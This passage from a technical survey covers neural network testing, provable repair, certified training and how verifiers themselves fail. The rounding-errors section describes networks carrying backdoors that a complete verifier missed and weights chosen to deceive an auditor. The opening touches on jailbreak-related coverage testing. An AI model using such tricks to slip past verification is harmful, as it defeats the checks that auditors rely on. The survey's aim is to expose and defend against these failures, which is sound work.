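The neuron-level criteria rose more than twice as much for harmless requests as for successful jailbreaks, which makes them a poor guide for safety testing. RACC corrects this, but it separates successful jailbreaks from other harmful requests only slightly. It is also limited by its 100 starting prompts, which Wei and colleagues drew from the same benchmarks as the tests. The results therefore don't show whether RACC's directions would capture a kind of harm that nobody had thought to include. RACC addresses the problem of coverage counting irrelevant activity, but there is still little evidence that raising coverage uncovers unknown failures.

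### Why gradient search took over

A neural network's gradient can guide the search for violations because it shows how a small change to each input would affect the output. Ordinary programs often provide no such guidance. If a bug appears only when an input equals one particular 32-bit number, a test that misses by one gives no sign that it was close. Pei and colleagues needed about 120 milliseconds per image to run VGG-16 and compute its gradient on one graphics processor. Even DeepCheck's ranking relies on gradients, because a pixel's coefficient along a path is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel.

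Gradient methods can also search directly for a violation, without first choosing a path or a neuron to cover. *RobOT* (2021) lists four standard attacks that researchers also use to generate tests, including the two that Harel-Canada and colleagues adapted. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a test generator that combines gradient steps with binary search and works even on large models. The same survey calls concolic testing limited because activated neurons give only a shallow picture of a network's behaviour.

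Gradient-based attacks can fail where symbolic execution succeeds. In the running example, both ReLUs are inactive on a quarter of the allowed inputs. The gradient is zero there, so an attack that starts in that region can't move, but a solver can try another path. The usual remedy is to restart the attack from several random points. With five random starts, the chance that all of them land in that region is only about one in a thousand.

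A failed search does not prove that the property holds, however long it ran. Sun and colleagues searched for pairs of similar images with the highest ratio of the difference in a digit classifier's outputs to the difference between the images. Around one image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, but their directed search found a ratio of 10.38, and the true maximum may be higher.

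DeepXplore also failed to find any disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by a single image. The two networks probably disagree on some input, but the failed search doesn't show whether they do. Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often violations occur among inputs drawn in the same way, but it can't show that there are none.

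## Changing a network so that it meets the property

When a verifier or an attack finds a violation, developers can *repair* the trained network by changing some of its weights until the property holds. In *certified training*, developers use a verifier's bounds during training to make the finished network easier to prove safe.

Program repair usually begins with finding the fault. If a C program divides by zero, a programmer can often trace the zero back to one or two lines and edit them. An error in a network can rarely be traced to a few weights, because nearly every weight contributes to nearly every output. Many different changes would correct the error, and each would also affect the outputs for other inputs. *PRUNE* (2025), which patches networks to make them forget training data, notes that faults are harder to locate in networks than in programs. Most of the methods below search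 for a small change to the weights that produces the required outputs, without looking for a faulty weight.

The usual alternative is to retrain the network with the failing inputs added to its training data. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) object that retraining can take days or weeks, may introduce new errors, and requires the original training data, which the developer may no longer have. Fine-tuning on the failing inputs alone is faster, but increases the risk of *drawdown*, a loss of accuracy on inputs that the network used to get right.

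Repair is harder than verification in that every candidate repair is a new verification problem. A verifier searches for one input that violates the property, while a repair tool searches for weights that leave no such input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) analyzes whether changing at most k parameters can make a property hold. If the new values come from a finite grid, the problem lies in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class that contains NP and is probably larger. According to the paper, repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, which can break the property, so the rounded network must be checked again.

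### Repairing the running example

Suppose the running example must now satisfy o ≤ 1.5, which about 14% of the allowed inputs violate. Let v1 and v2 be the weights of the output layer:

```
o = v1·ReLU(x1 + x2) + v2·ReLU(x1 - x2)
```

Both weights are 1 at the start, and the repair may change only these two. The property covers infinitely many inputs, but each of the four activation patterns holds on a triangle of inputs, and o is linear within each triangle. A linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. The four triangles have five corners between them:

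| Corner (x1, x2) | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2·v1 ≤ 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2·v2 ≤ 1.5 |
| (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ 1.5 |

The constraints are linear in v1 and v2, so a linear-programming solver can find the smallest change that satisfies them. Both weights fall from 1 to 0.75, and the maximum output becomes exactly 1.5.

This repair multiplies every output by 0.75. To correct the output on 14% of the inputs, it changes the output on 75% of them, everywhere that at least one ReLU is active. Subtracting 0.5 from the output would also satisfy the property with the same total change in parameters, but it would change the output on every input. The size of the change in parameters is therefore only a rough guide to how much the network's behaviour changes.

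### Separating the activation pattern from the values

The output layer was easy to repair because v1 and v2 do not affect which ReLUs are active. Weights in earlier layers determine both a ReLU's value and the inputs on which it is active. If a repair lowered the weight on x2 in the first ReLU from 1 to 0.5, the boundary between active and inactive would move from x1 + x2 = 0 to x1 + 0.5·x2 = 0, and the corners of the triangles would move with it. A solver would have to find the weights and the activation patterns together, which is NP-hard even for a single layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier method of this kind could repair only three points on an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days.

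Their solution is to keep two copies of the network. The *activation channel* is a frozen copy of the original that decides which ReLUs are active. The *value channel* computes the output. Each of its ReLUs passes on its input if the matching ReLU in the activation channel is active, and returns 0 otherwise. The two copies start out identical, so this *decoupled network* initially computes the same function as the original. The repair then takes four steps:

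1. Divide the input set into regions within which the activation pattern stays the same.
2. List the corners of every region.
3. At each corner, write the output as a linear function of the changes to one chosen layer of the value channel.
4. Require the property at every corner, and have a linear-programming solver find the smallest change that satisfies all these constraints.

The output in step 3 is linear because the activation pattern is fixed and only one layer varies, so no unknown weight multiplies another. If the solver finds a solution, the property holds on the whole input set. If it proves that no solution exists, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can make the property hold, and the developer has to try another layer.

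In the running example, one of the smallest repairs to the hidden layer lowers both weights on x1 from 1 to 0.5 in the value channel:

```
p = 0.5·x1 + x2   if x1 + x2 > 0, otherwise 0
q = 0.5·x1 - x2   if x1 - x2 > 0, otherwise 0
o = p + q
```

The output now never exceeds 1.5, but this is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Near the corner (1, −1), the output jumps from about 1 to about 1.5 across the line x1 + x2 = 0, whereas the original network had no jumps. The tool therefore has to check a shared corner separately for each region that meets there. Running two channels also takes roughly twice the computation.

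### How much the repairs damaged

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they cut down to nine classes. The network correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary test photographs but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that networks commonly get wrong. The repair corrected all 752 in eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 but lowered that accuracy by 13 to 15 points. The comparison somewhat favors the repair method, because its figure comes from whichever layer turned out to give the smallest loss of accuracy when repaired.

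The next experiment used a digit classifier and 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of the same digit. The repair had to keep the right label at every point of every line, which meant meeting the requirement at 16,024 corners. It succeeded, and a repair of the last layer also raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, but lowered it by 5.9 points on clean ones. Fine-tuning with one choice of settings reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clean ones. With another choice, it lost 31 points. Fine-tuning can therefore give better average accuracy, but it does not guarantee the right label at points between its samples.

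The last experiment returned to Property 8 of ACAS Xu, for which Reluplex had found a counterexample. The property covers a five-dimensional box of inputs, but existing tools could list the linear regions of a network this size in at most two dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the box, which took 21 seconds. The repair introduced no errors on 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had handled correctly. Of another 5,466 inputs that had violated the property, 5,176 now satisfied it. The other 290 are still counterexamples, so the repaired network violates Property 8, although the proof for the ten slices is valid. To prove the property for the whole box, a developer would have to keep repairing the network and then run a verifier.

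### Repairs that keep the architecture

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) avoids the second channel. Its tool, APRNN, changes the ordinary network but adds constraints that hold each ReLU in a chosen state at the points to repair. For instance, both ReLUs in the running example are active at the input (1, 0). If w1 and w2 are their weights on x1, the output is w1 + w2 as long as neither weight becomes negative. The conditions w1 ≥ 0, w2 ≥ 0 and w1 + w2 ≤ 1.5 are all linear, and any weights that satisfy them correct the network at that input.

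The extra constraints can exclude good repairs, so a repair that switches some ReLU on or off may exist even when the solver finds no solution. APRNN can change the biases in all later layers as well as the weights in one layer, which allows more repairs and keeps the problem linear.

Tao and colleagues applied APRNN to VGG19 and ResNet152, image classifiers with roughly 144 million and 60 million parameters. They report that it was faster, scaled further and generalized better to similar inputs than both the decoupled method and REASSURE, a tool from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) that also alters the architecture. These networks are far larger than the ACAS Xu ones, but correcting a large network's outputs on a list of photographs can be easier than enforcing a property throughout a five-dimensional box of inputs to a small one.

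Bound propagation can cover a box without listing its regions. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) computes output bounds as functions of the new weights, then chooses weights whose bounds satisfy the property. The method made image classifiers and the language model BERT locally robust. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) first reduces how much the internal features vary across inputs that should receive similar treatment. It then bounds those features and solves for the smallest sufficient change to the final layer.

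### Language models and knowledge editing

Researchers have applied provable repair to transformers, mostly by changing layers close to the output. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) presents a method that guarantees the right label for every image on a repair list. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) enforces constraints on gradients in the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Such constraints control how much parts of the input influence an answer, but not whether the answer is true or harmless.

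*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of side effects. Its method repairs BERT and DistilBERT, two small transformers that classify text, by changing the layer just before the final one. An optimiser searches for a small weight change that makes the right label score at least 1 higher than any wrong label on every text to repair, and at least 0.3 higher on a separate list of texts whose answers should stay the same. The calculation treats these score differences as linear in the weights, which is only approximately true, so the tool repeats it until the differences on the repaired texts are large enough in the actual network.

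WARP corrected the model's answer to every text on the repair lists and preserved its answer to every text on the protection lists. The table shows the results on other texts, all of which the model had answered correctly just before WARP's repair step. It also shows the results of fine-tuning the whole model, for comparison.

| Model and task | Texts to repair | Other texts right after WARP | Other texts right after fine-tuning |
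|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 108 | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| BERT, sentiment | 105 | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| DistilBERT, entailment | 47 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| BERT, entailment | 50 | 86.2% | 87.4% |

In the sentiment task, both the protected texts and the others were Yelp reviews. All 800 protected reviews kept their labels, but 7% to 9% of the 2,000 others changed to the wrong label, just as a program patch can pass all its tests and still break other behaviour. Without a protected list, accuracy on other texts fell to nearly zero.

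WARP carried over to new attacks better than fine-tuning did. On DistilBERT's sentiment task, WARP raised accuracy on attacked texts outside the repair list from 22.3% to 69.0%, compared with 50.2% after fine-tuning. WARP also proves that the label can't change within a small distance of each repaired text's internal representation, but nobody knows which rewordings fall within that distance.

*Knowledge editing* works on much larger language models. It tries to change a single fact, such as who holds an office, without retraining. The best-known methods, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), treat one of the ordinary layers between the attention steps as a memory. A vector k that represents the subject acts as a key, and the layer's weight matrix W returns a vector that encodes what the model has stored about it. ROME replaces W with a new matrix W′ such that:

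```
W′·k = v_new          for the subject to edit
W′·K ≈ W·K            for a large sample K of other keys
```

This problem has a closed-form solution, so an edit takes little computation even in a model with billions of parameters. MEMIT spreads edits over several layers and can make thousands at once.

These equations guarantee far less than a repair does. They determine the vector that one layer returns for one key, but the later layers still have to turn that vector into the right words, and a rephrased question may produce a different key. They preserve other facts only approximately, and only for keys that resemble those in the sample. Hsu and colleagues classify these methods as heuristic, with no formal guarantee of correctness.

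An auditor therefore has to test an edited model on more than the target and protected texts. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning corrected every target text and kept at least 98% of the protected answers, yet up to 19% of the other texts came out wrong. Testing only the target and protected texts would have missed nearly all of the damage.

### Training with the verifier's bounds

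Certified training avoids some of these problems by making provability a goal from the start. Ordinary training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on each example. For local robustness, the ideal loss would be the worst one anywhere in the permitted region around the example, but computing it is as hard as verification. Attacks give an estimate that may be too low, and bound propagation gives one that may be too high:

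```
loss on an attacked input  ≤  true worst-case loss  ≤  loss computed from bounds
```

*Adversarial training* lowers the quantity on the left. It makes networks much harder to attack, but a stronger attack may still succeed, and it often remains hard to prove that the network meets the property. *Certified training* lowers the quantity on the right.

The simplest version, interval training, dates from 2018. At each step it computes interval bounds for a small box around every training image, calculates the loss from the worst scores these bounds allow, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains that training with the original method was unstable unless the boxes grew slowly to full size over hundreds of passes through the data.

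The running example shows why interval training can reduce accuracy. The network already satisfies o ≤ 2.5, but its interval bound is 4. With output weights of 1 and inputs between −1 and 1, this bound is the sum of the absolute values of the four hidden weights. Training could reduce it to 2.5 by shrinking the weights on x2 from ±1 to ±0.25, but the output would then hardly depend on x2. It could instead lower both output weights to 0.625, but the true maximum would then be 1.25, half of what the property allows. Either change lets the proof succeed, but loses behaviour that never violated the property. Singh and colleagues call this overregularisation.

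### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with intervals has given the best results in practice, even though intervals are among the loosest bounds available and tighter bounds should reduce this unnecessary loss. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) argues that training needs a loss function that changes smoothly as the weights change, which many tight bounds don't provide.

CROWN's rule for choosing the slope of a ReLU's lower line can make a bound jump. In the running example, each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, which is exactly where the rule switches between slopes 0 and 1. A tiny increase in both biases would select slope 1 for both ReLUs, and the lower bound on o would jump from 0 to about −2, while the interval bound would barely change. Gradient descent can't account for such a jump in advance because the gradient doesn't reflect it.

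*On the Paradox of Certified Training* tried to remove such jumps by modifying tight relaxations, but some of these lost most of their tightness as a result. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports a similar conjecture that interval bounds suit training because they are smoother. It also finds that on networks trained with intervals, interval analysis proves nearly as much as tighter linear bounds can, so the training has produced weights for which the simpler analysis loses little precision.

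The leading methods now combine interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, uses a weighted average:

```
loss = α·(loss from interval bounds) + (1 - α)·(loss on an attacked input)
```

With α = 1 this is interval training, and with α = 0 it is adversarial training. Values in between give an estimate that can lie closer to the true worst case. A related method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box around an input found by an attack. These bounds don't cover the whole region, so they can't prove that the property holds there, but the training loss doesn't have to be sound because a verifier can check the finished network separately. *Expressive Losses* also reports that approximating the exact loss more closely doesn't always produce a better network.

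The combined losses change which verifier can complete the proof. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method handled correctly.

| Training | Unchanged images | Proved by intervals | Proved by a complete verifier | Correct under attack |
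|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.49% | 54.22% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Interval analysis proved almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, although a complete verifier proved more about it than about the interval-trained network. MTL-IBP makes a network more accurate and more robust than interval training does, but the proofs then depend on branch and bound.

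### What certified training costs

Ladner and colleagues report current figures for the six MTL-IBP networks that a 2026 competition benchmark is based on. All six are seven-layer convolutional networks, a standard design for images. The TinyImageNet dataset has 200 classes. The time limit for α,β-CROWN was 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images for each network.

| Data and largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
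|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary training has long exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training therefore loses more than ten points of accuracy to protect against changes of 2/255, and nearly 40 to protect against changes of 8/255, which are still hard to see. Part of this gap arises because the certified networks are small convolutional networks, while the ordinary ones are larger and more modern. But Kaulen and colleagues confirm that certified networks are generally far less accurate than conventional ones on unchanged images.

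Accuracy and robustness must conflict when two photographs with different labels are so similar that their permitted regions overlap, because no classifier can be right throughout both regions. This probably explains little of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, since people can still recognise a photograph after changes of 8/255. An accurate and robust classifier should therefore be possible, even if nobody knows how to train one or prove that it works.

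Progress at small distances also suggests that the training methods cause part of the loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the interval-trained network in *CTBENCH* reached 67.49% standard and 55.99% certified accuracy, while the 2026 network of ordinary width reached 83.54% and 66.04%. Both numbers could not have risen if the trade-off were fixed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) similarly found that certified losses reduced resistance to attacks when tuned for tight bounds, but could increase it when tuned for resistance.

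The evidence at larger distances is less encouraging. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method and dataset and compared the best available combinations of standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods, including the original interval training, gave broadly similar results. The researchers conclude that progress there has stalled since interval training appeared. Some of the apparent progress elsewhere came from poor tuning of older methods, one of which gained nearly 6 points of standard accuracy at 2/255 with better settings.

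Published figures are also too optimistic because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison.

Verification time is also becoming a constraint. The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but the verifier left 14.33% of its images undecided, so the wide network could be the more robust of the two. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs. When they reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total time for their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the best trade-offs they found stayed the same.

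## Checking the verifier itself

A verifier is itself a program, so it can return a wrong answer even if the theory behind it is sound. A false proof is much harder to notice than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, and most tools report it only as "unsat". A false proof can result from an error in the mathematics of a transfer rule, a bug in the code, or the difference between real numbers and the rounded numbers that computers use.

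An error in the mathematics can be as small as one missing term. The correct upper line for an unstable ReLU is u/(u − l)·(x − l). Suppose a developer leaves out the last l and writes u/(u − l)·x. In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the faulty rule gives p ≤ a/2 and q ≤ b/2. Back-substitution then gives:

```
o  =  p + q  ≤  (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 - x2)/2  =  x1  ≤  1
```

The tool would report a proof that the output never exceeds 1, although it is 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

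Bugs can also enter when a developer turns correct rules into code or connects that code to other software. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, which classify images. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. The other tools could not expose the error during the competition because none of them found a counterexample to any of those queries.

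### Rounding errors

A 32-bit floating-point number has room for about seven decimal digits. Near 10^8, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. The order of the operations therefore changes the result:

```
(10^8 + 1) - 10^8  =  0
(10^8 - 10^8) + 1  =  1
```

Suppose a network computes (10^8 + x) − 10^8 for x between 0 and 1. Its output can be as high as 1 in exact arithmetic, but a verifier that calculates bounds in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets an upper bound of 0. It would wrongly certify that the output never exceeds 0.5.

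Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But branch and bound closes a case as soon as the bound passes the threshold, however narrowly, so a tiny error can change the answer. A developer who wants to deceive an auditor can also choose weights that make the errors large.

In 2020, Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to find misclassified images inside regions that a complete verifier had declared safe. Soon afterwards, Zombori and others built a network with a backdoor that a complete verifier missed because rounding removed the backdoor's effect from the verifier's calculations.

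The standard remedy is *directed rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example above, 10^8 + x then lies between 10^8 and 10^8 + 8. Subtracting 10^8 leaves a range of 0 to 8, which contains every true output, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of a false proof.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, reports that few neural network verifiers use directed rounding rigorously. PyRAT does so on CPUs, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program control the direction of rounding, so that version can't guarantee that its results are sound despite rounding errors. Some other tools propagate bounds with directed rounding but pass the remaining cases to an optimisation solver whose rounding may be unsound. In preliminary experiments, Tsao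 and Talbot found unsound results from several leading verifiers. They propose JET, a solver that combines directed rounding with case splitting on a GPU.

Directed rounding makes a proof reliable for the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network also rounds its numbers. Suppose the property is that the output is at least 0.5 when x = 1. A verifier that simplifies the formula to (10^8 − 10^8) + x gets exactly 1 and proves the property. A deployed program that computes (10^8 + x) − 10^8 in single precision returns 0 and violates it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore applies verification to the network's C code, including its floating-point operations. It tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on a benchmark of 912 examples. The largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, about 800 times fewer than VGG-16.

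### What the competitions have revealed

Rounding affected the 2025 competition. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a small tolerance. The rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

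Tolerances can make contradictory answers both count as correct. In the running example, the property o ≤ 2 is true. The input x1 = 1.00001, x2 = 0 lies just outside the permitted box and gives an output of 2.00002. If the judges allow a small tolerance on the inputs, they accept this point as a counterexample even though the property is true.

Ladner and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by requiring every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, then running the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the judges did not use the result to penalise tools that had reported a proof. A tool could therefore still earn points for claiming that o ≤ 2 is false by submitting x1 = 1, x2 = 0. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical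 details of how the software runs the network.

The table shows how many incorrect results each listed tool had in the regular track in 2026. The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had none.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas (14) |
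| ACT | 10 | Distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generated road scenes (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which matter much less because a simple check catches them. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP are harder to interpret because the published totals don't separate false proofs from counterexample failures. The two best tools proved 418 of the benchmark's 1,080 queries and found counterexamples to the rest. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of those 418, so at most 28 of its errors concerned provable queries. At least 58 concerned queries with a real violation, for which it either reported a false proof or failed to supply a valid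 counterexample.

A low error count is also weak evidence that a tool's proofs are sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and can report "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors. Most of those 204 properties probably hold, but SobolBox did not prove any of them.

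The 2023 vision transformer benchmark still has the same weakness. Its designers removed nearly every query with a counterexample that an attack could find, and no tool found a counterexample in 2026, so a false proof would have earned full points that year. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. Its proofs may all be correct, but ACT's lead is surprising because it solved only 24.5% of the queries on another image benchmark, where α,β-CROWN solved 80%.

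### Tests with known answers

One way to catch false proofs is to give verifiers queries that have a known violation. Most verifiers run an attack first and would find an easy violation before attempting a proof, so Zhou and colleagues trained networks with counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find.

For each chosen input, Zhou and colleagues picked a random point in the permitted region and a random wrong label. They then trained the network to give the wrong label at that point and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They kept the margin for the wrong label small, because a larger one made the point easier for attacks to find. The two goals conflict, and correcting the network at one attacked point often broke it at earlier ones, so they also kept a list of recent attacks and reused them in training. Afterwards, they discarded every case in which a stronger attack found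 a violation or training had failed to make the planted point a violation.

SoundnessBench has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It also includes ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume every property is false. However, Kaulen and colleagues reported that every query in the 2025 competition's version had a violation. The 2026 competition's version included at least 14 true properties. α,β-CROWN made its only error of that competition on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed.

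*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers on queries whose correct answers are known from how the queries were built. It reports several numerical tolerance problems and one coding bug in widely used verifiers.

Developers can also test the bounds during a run. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the computed bounds. This check would expose the faulty ReLU rule above as soon as a sample had an output greater than 1.

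### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can avoid the need for trust by writing down its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the property o ≤ 2.5, the certificate could list the three cases from branch and bound:

```
case              facts used                         conclusion
a ≤ 0             p = 0,  q ≤ b/2 + 1,  b ≤ 2        o ≤ 2
a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0      p = a,  q = 0,  a ≤ 2              o ≤ 2
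a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0      p = a,  q = b,  a + b = 2·x1       o ≤ 2
```

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each fact follows from the network and the input limits, and that the facts imply the conclusion. Its check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the bounds, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A bug in the verifier could still produce a bad certificate, but the checker would reject it.

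One version of Marabou produces proof trees of this kind. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proofs take up a lot of memory, because their size depends heavily on the number of splits. It also reports that the verifier is slower, because it has to switch off any optimisation that its proof format doesn't support.

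Elboher and colleagues propose shortening the proofs by simplifying the network first. Suppose a neuron's output always lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and the neuron feeds into the next layer with a weight of 2. The tool can replace the neuron with an unknown number between 0.6 and 0.8 that is added to the next layer. If the property holds for every number in that range, it also holds for the original network. CORA, another verifier, merges groups of neurons with similar bounds in this way.

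The certificate then needs one proof that the property holds for the smaller network and another that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. To save work, the verifier first checks the smaller network without recording a proof. If it finds a violation that the original network doesn't share, it restores some detail and tries again. It writes the certificate only once it has proved the property. Elboher and colleagues expect this method to make proofs considerably smaller, but they present it as work in progress and have not yet measured the savings.

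A certificate doesn't remove every source of error. The checker still needs the right network and property. If someone wrote "and" instead of "or" in the property, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong property. Its guarantee also applies only to the network as a mathematical function, unless it models the deployed program's arithmetic.

### Checking the transfer rules once

Certificates require a new check for every answer. Another approach is to prove each transfer rule sound once, for every possible input. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, use ConstraintFlow, a small programming language in which developers write transfer rules as equations. A tool called ProveSound passes each rule to a constraint solver, which either proves it sound or returns a counterexample. For the faulty ReLU rule, the question is whether there are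 values l < 0 < u and an x between them for which:

```
max(0, x)  >  u/(u - l) · x
```

The incorrect upper line fails, for example, when l = −2, u = 2 and x = 2, because ReLU returns 2 but the line gives 1. The correct line has no such counterexample. A compiler then turns the rule into a program that a verifier can run. The proof covers only the equations, so a compiler bug or rounding error could still make the program unsound.

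Because the solver checks every rule, whoever writes the rules doesn't have to be reliable, so Gu and colleagues let language models write them. A model proposes several candidates, and a simple program checks their syntax, for instance that they use "and" instead of "&&", which ConstraintFlow doesn't accept. A second model repairs any errors, and ProveSound checks the remaining candidates.

If none of the candidates is sound, the system measures how badly each one fails. Suppose a model generates the rule that ReLU always returns a value between 0 and 1. For inputs between 1 and 3, the true output can be 3, so the rule is wrong by 2. A sound rule scores 0. The system returns the best failed candidate to the model with its score and a counterexample, which provides more information than "wrong" alone.

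Gu and colleagues tested the method on HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. They knew of no published DeepPoly rule for it that was sound for every input, so the model could not have memorised one. The model, Llama 4 Maverick, produced a sound rule. The published version (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2026, in *SAIL*) adds a fallback in case the search fails. For most functions, the fallback rule is that the output could be any number, which is sound but useless. The system never needed the fallback in their experiments, and its rules for common functions were about as good as those written by experts.

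### A verifier written by an AI system

An AI system wrote the entire verifier Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, optimised slopes and an external optimisation solver with its own branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. It came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that researchers had developed for years, and had no incorrect results. Wehbe and Bak also worked on the verifier nnenum, which Bak first published about five years earlier and which had 58 incorrect results.

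Vibecheck's record is good evidence that it has no common, serious bugs. It found 39 violations in SoundnessBench without reporting a false proof, and correctly answered all 100 queries built from 3-SAT formulas. But 375 of its 1,947 proofs came from four benchmarks in which no tool found a valid counterexample, so a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed. α,β-CROWN also proved many of the same properties, which makes false proofs less likely, but the two tools use some of the same mathematics and could share an error.

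The same doubts apply to verifiers that people wrote, as Marabou's results in 2023 showed. A certificate is therefore a better reason to trust a proof than the tool's ranking or its author's reputation. Without a certificate, the auditor can test the verifier by planting known violations in networks similar to the one under audit, and can compare its answers with those of a verifier that uses different methods and directed rounding.

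The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. If each proof came with a certificate, an auditor could rely on Vibecheck's answers without reading the code Claude wrote.

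## Applying the methods to transformers and large models

Nearly all the proofs described so far concern networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers also use products, exponentials and divisions, which verifiers can only bound loosely. Language models are far larger than most networks researchers have verified, and they generate text by running the network repeatedly, while most verifiers analyse a single pass.

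### Products, softmax and layer normalisation

If a query q and a key k are single numbers between −1 and 1, interval analysis puts their product between −1 and 1, which is exact if q and k vary independently. But a token can attend to itself, so its query and key may depend on the same numbers. If q and k both equal x, the product is x², which is never negative, yet interval analysis still gives −1 to 1.

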